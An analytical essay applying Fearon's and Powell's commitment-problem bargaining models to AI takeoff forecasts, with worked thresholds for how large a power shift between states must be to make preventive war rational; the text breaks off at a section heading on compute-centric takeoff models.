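# Do AI takeoff models imply power shifts large enough to break bargains between states?

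## How a shift in power can break a deal, and what takeoff models measure

Bargaining theory treats war as a failure of negotiation. Political scientists use it to study when two states will fight over something even though some way of dividing it would have left both better off. Takeoff models, which come from artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting, estimate how fast AI capability and economic output would grow once AI systems take over much of the research that improves AI.

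A state with the most advanced AI might outgrow its rivals within a few years, or even a few months, and the rivals might see this coming and attack while they still could. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces the idea that uneven growth causes wars back to Thucydides. Whether AI would make growth uneven enough to cause a war is a quantitative question.

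### Why rivals normally prefer a deal

The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that both sides know beforehand that war is destructive. The puzzle is therefore why they do not agree in advance on roughly the outcome a war would bring and avoid the damage.

Suppose two states dispute a prize, such as territory, trade or influence over third countries. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war, the winner takes the whole prize, and the war destroys the equivalent of 10 percent of the prize on each side. (These numbers are illustrative.) Fighting is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 percent of the prize to each state, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 40 percent, such as an even one. The 20 percent left after each state gets 40 is the bargaining surplus, and it equals the total the war would have destroyed.

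Let p be the rising state's chance of winning a war, c_R its cost of fighting and c_D its declining rival's cost, with both costs measured as shares of the stakes. The rising state accepts any share above p − c_R, and the declining state prefers peace as long as the rising state's share is below p + c_D. The range between these limits has width c_R + c_D, whatever the value of p. A state with a 90 percent chance of victory therefore gets a better deal than one with a 50 percent chance, but lopsided power does not by itself cause wars, because some deal is still better for both sides than fighting. Higher costs widen the range. In Fearon's example, the prize is $100, each side has an even chance of winning and war costs each side $20, so every split from about $31–$69 to $69–$31 is better for both than fighting.

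The result rests on three assumptions that Fearon considers mild: there is some true probability of victory, leaders do not like to gamble for its own sake, and the states can divide the prize or make up the difference with money or other concessions. He sees two main ways rational states can still end up at war. The first is secrecy, because states have reason to hide or exaggerate what they know about their own strength. AI may make this worse because, as Rendall and colleagues note, AI capability is much harder to count than planes or missiles. The second is the commitment problem, which can arise even when both sides know everything.

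### A promise that nothing can enforce

Now suppose the prize is a stream of yearly benefits, and the rising state's chance of winning jumps from 50 to 90 percent next year and stays there. If benefits a year away are worth 96 percent as much as the same benefits today (a discount factor, δ, of 0.96), this year accounts for 4 percent of the stream's total value and all later years for the other 96 percent.

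From next year, the rising state could get 90 − 10 = 80 percent by fighting, so it will not accept less, and the declining state can get at most 20 percent. The best peace the declining state can hope for gives it all of this year's benefits and a fifth of the rest, which is worth 4 + 0.96 × 20, or about 23 percent. Attacking today is worth 40 percent, so it attacks.

This leaves both states worse off. If the rising state could bind itself to an even split for good, each would have 50 instead of 40. But no court or police force stands above states to enforce such a promise, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. Next year the rising state will have the power and the motive to ask for more, and because everyone can foresee this, its promise isn't credible now.

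Fearon's formal version has the rising state make a demand in every period, which its rival accepts or answers with war. With p₁ and p₂ as the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, the declining state attacks at once if

δp₂ − p₁ > (1 − δ)c_D.

(Fearon measures the cost in units of one period's benefits, so the right-hand side of his version of the inequality has (1 − δ)².) With the example's numbers, the inequality holds once p₂ exceeds about 52.5 percent, so a shift of about 2.5 percentage points would start a war.

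Such a surprisingly small shift is enough because the rising state makes the demands. In every later year, it takes the whole surplus and leaves the declining state only what that state would have got from a war, after subtracting the costs of fighting. The declining state bears the equivalent of those costs whether or not it fights, so they hardly deter it from fighting now. If it can count on keeping the surplus itself, as in the 90 percent example, the shift has to be far larger, exceeding roughly the whole surplus, before peace becomes impossible.

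In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept from a stronger rival, not because it expects an invasion. This can happen even when neither state is malicious or mistaken about the other's aims. His main example is Germany before the First World War. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been worthless once Russia was strong enough to press harder. Fearon argues that this probably made Berlin more willing to risk war, though he does not claim it was the only cause.

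He also says that if the rising state can hand over some of the sources of its new strength, doing so removes the reason to attack it. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too.

### What a takeoff model measures

The idea behind takeoff is a feedback loop. AI systems help write software and run research, and better systems may help build still better ones. Rendall and colleagues describe the loop as running through algorithms, chip quality and chip-making capacity. Cotton-Barratt's essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, on how rapid AI progress could lead to all-out conflict, loosely describes takeoff as the automation of scientific and technological research, with military technology speeding up along with everything else.

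Takeoff here means the period between AI that does a modest share of cognitive work and AI that does all of it and more. A takeoff model is a set of equations that starts from assumptions about investment, chips and the difficulty of finding new ideas, and projects a path of growth through that period.

Many such models measure capability in effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a developer triples its computation in a year and finds algorithms that get the same result from half the computation, its effective compute grows sixfold.

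The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. If the quantity grows by a factor of G each year, its doubling time is 12 × ln 2 / ln G months, so sixfold annual growth means doubling in a little under five months. The doubling time stays constant under steady exponential growth and shrinks in an accelerating takeoff.

People disagree about how far it would shrink. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues object that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything, which would slow economic growth more than software progress.

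### Why a growth rate is not yet a power shift

Suppose two states follow the same path of AI progress, one of them six months behind. If effective compute doubles every six months, the leader always has twice as much as the follower. Both may become thousands of times more capable without changing that ratio, and this growth alone gives neither a reason to attack. But if progress accelerates while the lag stays the same, the gap widens. With a doubling time of two months and a lag of six, the leader has eight times as much effective compute as the follower.

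Even an eightfold gap is little help in predicting who would win a war. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon himself argues that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade, whatever AI the attacker has. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. If Fearon is right, a huge lead in effective compute might barely change p where vital interests are at stake.

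Getting from a takeoff model to a verdict on bargaining therefore takes four steps:

1. Growth: how fast the leading state's AI capability rises, and whether the rise accelerates.
2. The gap between rivals: what that growth does to the ratio of their capabilities, given the follower's lag and its chances of catching up.
3. The chance of winning: how far the capability ratio raises p, the rising state's probability of victory.
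4. The comparison with the cost of conflict: whether p rises by more, between one chance to renegotiate and the next, than the bargaining surplus can absorb.

Takeoff models estimate growth and provide some of what is needed to work out the gap. The other two links depend on military technology, the damage a war would do, and how often the two governments can revise their deal. Even a very fast takeoff can leave the deal intact if any one link is weak.

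### Two kinds of bargain

AI could break two kinds of deal. The first is a general settlement, in which rival states keep dividing territory, trade and influence while AI changes their relative power. It depends on a promise that whichever state comes out ahead will not use its strength to rewrite the terms.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. They consider the hardest case to be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Their "power shift problem" is a practical version of Fearon's difficulty. A penalty that would restrain a government today, such as losing a large sum of money or damaging its reputation, may look trivial to the same government after AI has multiplied its wealth and power. They are more hopeful where rivals doubt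 that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it against them, because those rivals need less reassurance. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers mutual restraint and assurance to threats of preventive attack.

The second kind of deal limits AI itself, such as a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every domain). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that under certain conditions a moratorium is in a state's own interest because of the risk of losing control of such systems.

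In an agreement of this sort, unlike a general settlement, the states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. Fearon treats strategic territory the same way. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon adds that such concessions lead to war only if even the smallest feasible one abruptly changes the military odds. By this reasoning, AI limits that states can tighten or loosen in small steps would be safer than a single limit that shifts power abruptly when crossed.

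Secrecy also matters more here. According to another chapter of the Perry World House volume, large computing clusters are fairly easy to see, but it is hard to verify what they are running, and better algorithms let a state get more out of the same chips. So a state could in principle keep to a limit on hardware and still pull ahead.

The two bargains also affect each other. If an agreement to restrain AI holds, it removes the power shift that endangers the general settlement, but if it lapses, the shift may return more concentrated. Cotton-Barratt thinks a lasting slowdown would help but is warier of temporary pauses, because progress after a pause, or secret work during it, could be more explosive.

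### Who has connected takeoff with commitment problems

Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a state about to build a superweapon. Its rival might gladly offer something in return for a promise never to use the weapon, but has no reason to believe the promise and so may attack first. He argues that governments mostly keep such promises today because they will deal with each other again and can punish one another for breaking them. A state that got far enough ahead in a takeoff could become impossible to punish, and a rival that foresaw this might see no better option than war.

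He separates this case, in which no stable peace exists, from the case in which a stable peace exists but leaders fail to find it in time. His main remedy for the second case is an early agreement on how to share the power that AI brings, as well as its material benefits. Sharing power this way resembles the transfers of strength that Fearon had in mind.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also warn that merely pursuing an AI monopoly on power could tempt rivals to act while they still can. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, by contrast, concludes that a fast takeoff would probably make war less likely, because the state left behind would be too weak to strike pre-emptively.

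The two positions differ mainly over timing. In the earlier example, a declining state that sees the shift coming a year ahead gets 40 from fighting and attacks, while one that notices only after its rival's chance of winning has reached 90 percent would get 10 − 10 = 0 and gives way. A faster shift therefore raises the danger only if the declining state can still see it happening and act on it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even a rapid takeoff would probably be slow enough for China to detect and respond to, especially in its early stages. But it adds that China might track American progress accurately and still fail to predict its consequences.

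All of these arguments are verbal, and nobody appears to have put the growth figures of a takeoff model into the bargaining condition. A limited search found no such calculation, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because formal work on the AI race is growing. RAND, an American research institute, has published a mathematical model for comparing strategies in the race to AGI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyzes a series of games between the competitors and finds that shared risks, such as misuse or misaligned AI, could create conditions for cooperation. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the variables that would make a preventive war over AGI more or less likely.

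## How large a shift within one period breaks a deal

In the example of two states dividing a stream of yearly benefits, a jump from a 50 to a 90 percent chance of victory made war unavoidable. A far smaller jump was enough if the rising state could dictate the terms. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2004) worked out how large a jump must be to rule out peace no matter who sets the terms. He compared what the declining state can secure by fighting now with the most it could get by waiting.

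### Fighting now or waiting one period

Count the whole stream of benefits, present and future, as 1. If the declining state attacks today, it wins everything with probability 1 − p and bears its own cost of fighting, so it can expect

1 − p − c_D.

Now suppose it waits. At best, the rising state lets it have all the benefits of the current period, which make up a share 1 − δ of the total. One period later, the rising state's chance of winning is p + Δ, and by going to war it could secure p + Δ − c_R of everything still to come. It will not settle for less, so the declining state can get at most the remainder. Waiting is therefore worth no more than

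(1 − δ) + δ[1 − (p + Δ − c_R)].

If fighting is worth more than this ceiling, the declining state attacks. Rearranging the terms gives Powell's condition for a breakdown (he writes d and r for the two costs):

δΔ > (1 − δ)p + c_D + δc_R.

Each term on the right-hand side helps keep the peace. The declining state's cost of war, c_D, deters it from attacking today. The rising state's cost, c_R, limits what it can demand next period, because it would bear that cost if it fought then. The remaining term, (1 − δ)p, is the share of the current period's benefits that the rising state could claim at its present odds of winning, but can give up to placate the declining state.

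Suppose each state has an even chance of winning a war today, fighting costs each side 10 percent of the stakes, and the discount factor is 0.96 a year. The shift in power (Δ) must then exceed 22.5 percentage points within the year to break a deal. With a shift of exactly 22.5 points, the rising state would have a 72.5 percent chance of winning next year and, after subtracting the cost of war, could secure 62.5 percent of the stakes. That leaves 37.5 percent for the declining state, worth 36 percent today. If the declining state also received everything at stake this year, worth another 4 percent, its total would be 40 percent, the same as it would get by attacking now.

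The threshold depends mostly on how costly war would be. The table gives illustrative values for other costs, always starting from even odds.

| Cost of war to each side (share of the stakes) | Shift needed within a year, if the states can revise the deal yearly | Shift needed within a month, if they can revise it monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.2 points | 4.2 points |
| 5% | 12.3 points | 10.2 points |
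| 10% | 22.5 points | 20.2 points |
| 20% | 42.9 points | 40.2 points |
| 30% | no shift is large enough | no shift is large enough |

If war would cost each side more than about 23 percent of the stakes, even a shift from a 50 percent chance of winning to certain victory within a year does not meet the condition. The starting odds matter mainly because they limit how much the rising state can gain. If war would cost each side 10 percent, a state that already has more than about a 76 percent chance of winning cannot gain enough to meet the condition.

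These figures assume that the rising state would suffer the same losses in a war next year as in a war today. If it expected to win next year without any losses, c_R would drop out, and a shift of 12.5 points would be enough to break a deal.

The threshold also depends somewhat on how the damage from war is counted. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) replaces the two states' separate costs with a single fraction d of the prize that war destroys, whoever wins. For very patient states, a shift of Δ then breaks the deal if Δ(1 − d) > d. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the shift must exceed 25 percentage points, compared with 20 when each side bears a separate cost of 10 percent. The threshold is higher because the winner gets a damaged prize, so each extra percentage point of winning chance is worth only 0.8 percent of the original prize. With the yearly discount factor of 0.96,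 the threshold rises to about 28 points.

### The general form

Powell's inequality for rival states is a special case of a broader result. It covers any two parties that divide a stream of benefits, cannot bind themselves to future divisions, and can each use some costly form of power to lock in a share. Let M be the payoff that a party can guarantee itself whatever the other does, which game theorists call its minmax payoff. Let B be the total value of the stream, and let E stand for an expected value. Every possible outcome of the bargaining is then wasteful if

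δE[M_R(next period)] − M_R(now) > B − [M_R(now) + M_D(now)].

A deal fails when the expected shift in the rising side's guaranteed payoff exceeds the bargaining surplus.

The same inequality has a simpler reading. Cancelling M_R(now) and moving one term gives

M_D(now) + δE[M_R(next period)] > B,

so the deal fails when the amount one side can lock in today and the amount the other can lock in tomorrow add up to more than there is to divide. In the example, a shift of 22.5 points produces claims of 40 and 60 percent, which just fit. The jump to a 90 percent chance of victory produces claims of 40 and about 77 percent, and no division can satisfy both.

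Because the condition uses the expected shift, a chance of a large shift can be enough to break a deal. Suppose the rising state's probability of victory is equally likely to go from 50 to 100 percent within a year or to stay at 50. The expected shift is 25 points, which exceeds the threshold of 22.5.

Powell found the same mechanism in models of different kinds of conflict. In Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's account of coups, a rich elite seizes power during an economic crisis because its threat of a coup will lose force when the crisis ends, and the poor majority will then have no reason to keep taxes low. In Fearon's account of long civil wars, rebels fight while the government is temporarily weak because it will probably recover soon and could then take back any concessions. Powell compared his condition with the exact results of these and other models and found little or no difference.

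### Why no bargaining procedure gets around it

A side's guaranteed payoff does not depend on who makes the offers, how many rounds the talks last or whether a mediator takes part. As long as each side remains free to attack, it will reject any deal worth less to it than attacking. So if the two guaranteed payoffs add up to more than the total to be divided, no deal can satisfy both sides, even with better diplomacy.

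A smaller shift leaves room for a peaceful deal under this test, but the states may still fail to reach one. In Fearon's version of the problem, where the rising state makes all the demands, a shift of only about 2.5 points leads to war in the same example. Between roughly 2.5 and 22.5 points, the outcome depends on how the two sides split the surplus. A rising state that wants to avoid an attack therefore has a reason to leave more of the surplus to its rival.

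The threshold also depends on what each state already holds. In an earlier model of Powell's, the declining state makes the offers, but the current division of territory stays in place until the rising state can credibly threaten war. If the rising state starts with half the territory and keeps it for the first year, the declining state gets half of that year's benefits instead of all of them, and the threshold falls from 22.5 to 20.4 points. The difference disappears as the states become more patient, because a single year then matters less.

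States can also fight when power is not shifting. Powell's 2006 article describes a state that can deter its rival only by spending heavily on arms every year. If a war might remove the threat for good, attacking could be cheaper than deterring the rival forever. In 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely could push the United States into war or dictatorship.

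### The limit on what a state can hand over at once

The rising state cannot prevent war by offering the declining state more, even though war would leave the rising state worse off too. In the example with a jump to 90 percent, the declining state gets 40 percent of the stakes by fighting and at most about 23 percent by waiting, so an extra transfer worth about 17 percent of the stakes would close the gap. The rising state would still keep about 60 percent in the long run, compared with the 40 percent it would get from a war today.

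Seventeen percent of the stakes is more than four years' worth of benefits, but the rising state has only one year's worth to give before power shifts. In the best case for the declining state, the rising state has already given up all of that. Because of the commitment problem, it can't credibly promise to transfer the rest later. Powell's condition therefore depends on a limit to how much one side can transfer within a single period.

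Loans might relax the limit. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* adds a bond market to the standard bargaining model, so a state can borrow against the future. Whether the temptation to attack leads to war then depends on the kind of power shift and on conditions in the debt market. A state that expects to become much richer might be able to borrow a large sum and pay its rival up front, if lenders trust it to repay.

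As Fearon noted, the rising state can also give up some of its future strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) shows that shifts in power never lead to war when both sides know all the relevant facts and can negotiate over the sources of their power. States have done this by creating demilitarized zones or abandoning weapons programmes. On his account, wars over shifting power happen when such negotiations are impossible or not worthwhile, for instance because of domestic politics or third parties.

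For AI, this would mean negotiating over things like chips, data centres or access to the most advanced systems. A state could make such a concession today, before it has the power to back out, but the concession is worth little if the state can secretly rebuild what it gave up.

### Does faster bargaining help?

If the two governments can revise their deal every month, the period is a month and the discount factor rises to about 0.9966. With even odds and war costs of 10 percent on each side, the threshold is 20.2 points, only a little lower than the 22.5 points for yearly bargaining. It falls because the rising state can now hand over only a month's benefits before its position improves. The cost of a war stays the same however often the governments bargain, so the threshold can't fall below the sum of the two costs, which is 20 points here.

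The pace of change needed to break a deal depends on how often the states bargain. If they bargain monthly, the rising state would have to gain 20 points between one meeting and the next. A steady gain of 30 points over a year is only 2.5 points a month, which falls far short.

Switching from yearly to monthly talks would not save a deal that would otherwise fail. The test covers only one period, but the rising state will be able to claim the same amount a year from now however often the two sides meet before then. A deal that passes the test every month may therefore still fail because of the total shift. Krainin (2015) connects such long-term shifts to the same commitment problem.

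### Surprise attacks and strategic concessions

Power can also shift within a period because of what the states do while they negotiate. If striking first brings a military advantage, a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first. Powell shows that this has the same effect as a shift in power. Where war destroys a fifth of the prize and the states are patient, bargaining must fail if a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks first than when its rival does. If the odds are otherwise even, a state would have to win more than 62.5 percent of the time when it attacks first and less than 37.5 percent of the time when its rival does.

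A similar threshold applies to concessions that are themselves a source of power. In Fearon's model, even a small abrupt jump in the odds can cause a war if the states care enough about the future. Powell attributes this to Fearon's assumption that war causes a fixed, one-time loss, which becomes negligible next to a long stream of benefits. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction d of the benefits, the jump must be at least d / (1 − d) to make war certain. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, the threshold is again 25 points.

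The same reasoning applies to an agreement limiting AI. If crossing the limit would change the odds by only a few points, then by Powell's accounting it would not make war certain, even if the change came all at once.

### How fast power has shifted in the past

In his book *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), Powell suggested that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause wars through this mechanism. He also warned that it is extremely hard to choose realistic numbers for such simple models.

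Data on military capabilities also show that large yearly swings are rare. *Commitment Problems*, an online teaching chapter, uses a standard index of these capabilities for pairs of countries that had a realistic chance of fighting between 1816 and 2010. It measures a power shift as the proportional change in the ratio of the two countries' capabilities from one year to the next. The median shift is 0.05 and the mean is 0.08. If two states start out equal and each one's chance of winning matches its share of their combined capabilities, the median shift changes that chance by about 1.3 percentage points, far less than the 22.5 points needed in the baseline example.

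Sudden shifts are easier to find in domestic politics, where a party can lose its majority, and much of its power, in a single election. An AI takeoff might change military power just as abruptly, but to break a deal in the baseline example, it would have to move the odds by more than 22.5 points within a year.

Historical evidence suggests that leaders respond to power shifts they expect. This is difficult to test because leaders' decisions depend on how strong a rival seems likely to become, and standard data record only how strong it was. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) used a statistical model's estimates of states' future power to measure what leaders could expect. They found that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, another state is more likely to start a war against it.

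Bell and Johnson's result supports the idea behind preventive war but does not show that the shifts exceeded Powell's threshold. It is also compatible with his view that economic growth shifts power too slowly to make war certain, because smaller shifts can still cause wars when the rising state demands most of the surplus, and shifts can add up over several years.

The simpler analysis in *Commitment Problems* finds a much weaker pattern. A militarized dispute is slightly more likely to begin when power shifts more over the following year, but the effect is negligible in practice. This is weaker evidence than Bell and Johnson's, because the chapter uses the changes that happened rather than the changes leaders could have predicted, and because many militarized disputes never become wars.

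Researchers can vary the size of the shift in a laboratory while holding other things constant. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had participants play a two-stage game in which the rising side makes an offer and the declining side accepts it or fights, with the odds moving towards the rising side between stages. Smaller shifts led to fewer preventive wars, as did letting the rising side commit to its promises. High costs of fighting almost eliminated such wars if the rising side's first offer was generous enough. Communication and repeated play also made war less likely. Governments would face far higher stakes than players in a laboratory, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for the size of shift that would break a real deal.

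## When the shift is spread over months or years

Powell's inequality covers only the shift in power that occurs before the next chance to revise the deal. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2015) models shifts that last any number of periods. In this model, slow but persistent shifts can cause a war that a one-period test would not predict.

Krainin wanted to connect bargaining models with power transition theory, an older school of thought that traces major wars to a challenger slowly catching up with the dominant state. The two had been hard to reconcile because military capabilities usually change by only a few percent a year. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. If Taylor was even partly right, either leaders were reacting to changes over many years or shifts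 much smaller than Powell's threshold were enough to cause war.

### Adding up the whole shift

Suppose the rising state has a one-in-three chance of winning a war today, the discount factor is 0.96 a year, and war destroys a fifth of everything at stake, whoever wins (c = 0.2). With these illustrative values, a one-year shift would have to exceed 27 percentage points to break a deal. If the rising state's chance of winning climbs steadily from 33 to 70 percent over three years, it gains about 12 points a year, so every yearly deal passes Powell's test.

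The declining state can also compare attacking today with staying at peace for good:

1. If it attacks today, it wins two times out of three, and the prize has lost a fifth of its value. Fighting is worth 2/3 × 80, or about 53 percent of the original stakes.
2. If it waits, the most it can hope for is to receive every benefit until the shift is complete. Three years of benefits make up 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5 percent, of the total value.
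3. After that, the rising state could secure 0.70 × 80 = 56 percent of the remaining stakes by fighting, so it will not settle for less. The declining state can get at most 44 percent of what remains, which is worth about 39 percent of the original total.
4. Peace is therefore worth at most about 50 percent, less than the 53 percent from attacking today.

The same steps give the general condition. Let S be the total rise in p over the whole shift, and let φ be the share of the total discounted stakes that falls after the shift is complete. Fighting now is worth (1 − p)(1 − c) to the declining state, and waiting is worth at most

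(1 − φ) + φ[1 − (p + S)(1 − c)].

Lasting peace is impossible if fighting is worth more, which happens when

S > (p + c/(1 − c))/φ − p.

If the benefits are the same size every year and the shift takes N years, φ = δ^N, which gives the one-period condition when N = 1. If AI made later benefits larger than today's, φ would be higher and the threshold lower.

The threshold can also be expressed as the factor by which the rising state's chance of winning, p, must grow each year. In the one-in-three example, p has to grow by a factor of 1.82 if the shift takes one year. If the shift takes twelve years, a factor of 1.09 a year is enough, because it raises p from 33 percent to about 95 percent.

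The table converts this condition into percentage points. The last column applies the same reasoning to the baseline example, in which the odds are even and war costs each side 10 percent of the stakes. The condition for that example is S > (p + c_D)/φ + c_R − p.

| Length of the shift | Share of the stakes still to come (φ) | Total shift needed, one-in-three example | Average per year, one-in-three example | Total shift needed, baseline example |
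|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96% | 27 points | 27 points | 23 points |
| 3 years | 88% | 33 points | 11 points | 28 points |
| 5 years | 82% | 38 points | 8 points | 34 points |
| 10 years | 66% | 54 points | 5 points | no shift is large enough |
| 12 years | 61% | 62 points | 5 points | no shift is large enough |
| 30 years | 29% | no shift is large enough | – | no shift is large enough |

Very long shifts cannot meet the condition because the declining state receives so much of the total value before they end. The first thirty years of benefits make up about 71 percent of that value. A state sure of receiving all of them would rather wait than fight for 53 percent, even if it expected to get nothing afterward. In the one-in-three example, the condition cannot hold for any shift that takes longer than 13 years.

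The condition also applies to any part of a shift. A steady rise of 50 points over ten years falls short of the 54 points needed to break the deal. But if 40 of those points came in the first three years, they would exceed the three-year threshold of 33, and the deal would fail.

### Why size matters more than speed in a short takeoff

For shifts that take up to a few years, speed hardly affects the threshold. In the one-in-three example, a one-month shift must exceed about 25 points and a three-year shift about 33, so a shift that takes 36 times as long has a threshold less than a third higher. A 40-point rise breaks the deal whether it takes a month or five years, while a 20-point rise does not meet the condition at any speed.

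Delay helps so little because a few years are a small part of a long future. Even if the rising state gave its rival everything for three years, the rival would get only 11.5 percent of the total value. If the states were less patient, with a discount factor of 0.90 instead of 0.96, three years of benefits would be worth 27 percent of the total, and the threshold for a three-year shift would rise from 33 to 47 points.

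Lengthening a takeoff from one year to three therefore moves the threshold by only about 5 points. The total rise in the leader's chance of winning matters much more. Speed can still matter indirectly, because faster growth may widen the gap between a leader and a follower a fixed number of months behind, and so make S larger.

A shift of 25 or 30 points is still very large. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, admits that requiring the shift to exceed the whole bargaining surplus may look implausible. One reason he gives is that states can respond to an economic shock by spending more of their resources on arms, so a big change in wealth need not become a big change in power. Under Krainin's result, the shift can be gradual but must still be large. A slower shift also gives the declining state more time to build up its forces, so S should measure the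 change in the odds after that buildup.

More frequent talks would not raise the threshold, because the calculation already assumes that the declining state receives every benefit until the shift is complete.

### When the rising state makes all the offers

So far, the calculation has assumed that the declining state gets the best peace it could. In Powell's 2006 version of the preventive-war game, the declining state makes the offers, giving its rival just enough to prevent an attack and keeping the rest of the surplus. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes a new demand every period and keeps the surplus. The threshold then becomes a much lower one, expressed as the rate at which power shifts.

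In the one-in-three example, suppose the declining state knows it will get only the equivalent of its war payoff from next year onwards. Each percentage point that its rival gains by then lowers the declining state's payoff by 0.96 × 0.8, or about 0.77 percent of the stakes. The rising state can compensate it only from this year's benefits, which are worth 4 percent of the stakes. The declining state could already expect about 53 percent of those benefits by fighting, so at most 1.87 percent of the stakes is left as compensation, enough to offset a loss of about 2.4 points.

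In general, the deal breaks if the rising state gains more in one period than

Δ = [(1 − δ)/δ] × [p + c/(1 − c)].

The threshold is about 2.4 points a year when the rising state has a one-in-three chance of winning, 3.1 points at even odds, and 4.2 points at a 75 percent chance. It rises because a stronger state could claim more of this year's benefits, so it has more to concede.

When the shift is spread over several years, the outcome depends on how much power shifts each year rather than on the total. Power can rise by 2 points a year for ten years, or 20 points in all, without a war, but a rise of 3 points in one year breaks the deal even if power never shifts again. A three-year takeoff that raised p by 5 points a year would shift power by 15 points, well below the total-shift threshold of 33 points, but it would cause a war at once if the rising state made all the offers.

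The rising state would still rather buy off its rival than fight, but it runs out of things to give. Powell also describes a version in which the benefits vary from one period to the next. War is then more likely when benefits are low, because the rising state has less to give. In the one-in-three example, a year with half the usual benefits would lower the threshold from 2.4 points to 1.2.

Outside help raises the threshold. Powell mentions foreign aid as one way to increase what the rising state can commit to giving. If a third country supplied the equivalent of another full year's benefits, and the rising state passed them on immediately, the threshold would rise to about 7.6 points.

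How often states bargain matters little if power shifts steadily. With monthly bargaining, the threshold is about 0.2 points a month, which is still about 2.4 points a year. But more frequent bargaining can make a sudden jump harder to offset, because it shortens the time for which the leader can bind itself. Suppose a new AI system raises the leader's chance of winning by one point in a single month, and nothing else changes that year. If a deal binds both sides for a year, the leader can offset the jump with a year's benefits. If either side can reopen the deal every month, the leader has only one month's benefits to offer, which cover a fifth of the jump.

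Powell (2012), in *Persistent Fighting and Shifting Power*, applies a related model to factions competing for control of a state. They too fight when power is shifting rapidly, partly to prevent an unfavourable shift. This could help explain why some wars last a long time or resume after a pause.

### Why the terms matter so much

The figures for a one-year shift, 2.4 and 27 points, differ because of who keeps the surplus after the shift. A declining state that expects to lose the surplus anyway gives up almost nothing by fighting.

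Intermediate cases lie on a straight line. Suppose the declining state receives all of this year's benefits and can count on a fixed share of the surplus from next year onwards. In the one-in-three example, each additional tenth of the surplus raises the one-year threshold by 2.5 points:

| Share of the later surplus the declining state keeps | One-year shift needed to break the deal |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 points |
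| A quarter | 8.7 points |
| Half | 14.9 points |
| All | 27.4 points |

A promise to share the surplus would therefore make a deal much safer, but nothing would force the rising state to keep it.

Fearon points out that the declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself now to fight next year rather than accept harsher demands, its rival would gain nothing by making them. The declining state's bargaining position would not get worse, so it would have no need to attack today. But next year, giving in will be no worse for it than fighting, so the threat isn't credible.

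This makes it hard to say which threshold applies to real governments. Either side can make or refuse proposals, so neither extreme is likely to describe their negotiations exactly. Below the higher threshold, peace may depend on whether the declining state has more than the rising state's word to protect its share, such as a third party that can withhold something the rising state needs.

### Why war may come some time after the shift begins

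Krainin also finds that a shift in power may cause war only after a delay. A declining state that expects the deal to eventually fail can still gain by enjoying peace for a while and attacking later, as long as its position does not get much worse in the meantime.

Suppose that in the one-in-three example, the rising state's chance of winning goes up by 1 point in the first year, 2 points in the second and 35 points in the third. The total is 38 points, above the three-year threshold of 33, so peace cannot last. The declining state has three main options:

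- Attack at once, which is worth 53.3 percent of the stakes.
- Keep the peace for good, which is worth at most 49.5 percent.
- Take all the benefits for two years and then attack, which is worth up to 54.8 percent.

Waiting two years is the best of these options. The rising state has no reason to start the war sooner either. Even if it receives nothing for two years and then has to fight, it can expect about 26.8 percent of the stakes, more than the 26.7 percent it could expect from fighting today.

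The same thing happens when the rising state makes all the offers. It can compensate its rival for the losses in the first two years, because each is below about 2.4 points, but not for the 35-point loss expected in the third. War therefore breaks out at the end of the second year.

An accelerating takeoff could follow this pattern, with AI changing the military balance slightly at first and then very quickly. Peace during the early stages would then be weak evidence that the deal could survive the later ones. The declining state would be most tempted to attack just before the fastest part of the shift, if it could see that part coming. If the shift were instead steady, at more than about 2.4 points a year, a declining state that expected the deal to fail would do better to attack immediately, because even a full year's benefits would not make up for the power it would lose by waiting.

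## Compute-centric models of how fast AI capability grows

The longer a takeoff lasts, the more a declining state can gain in peacetime before its position worsens. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson modeled how long a takeoff would last. The model is called compute-centric because it assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AI able to do all cognitive work, even with 2020 algorithms. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed.

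### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

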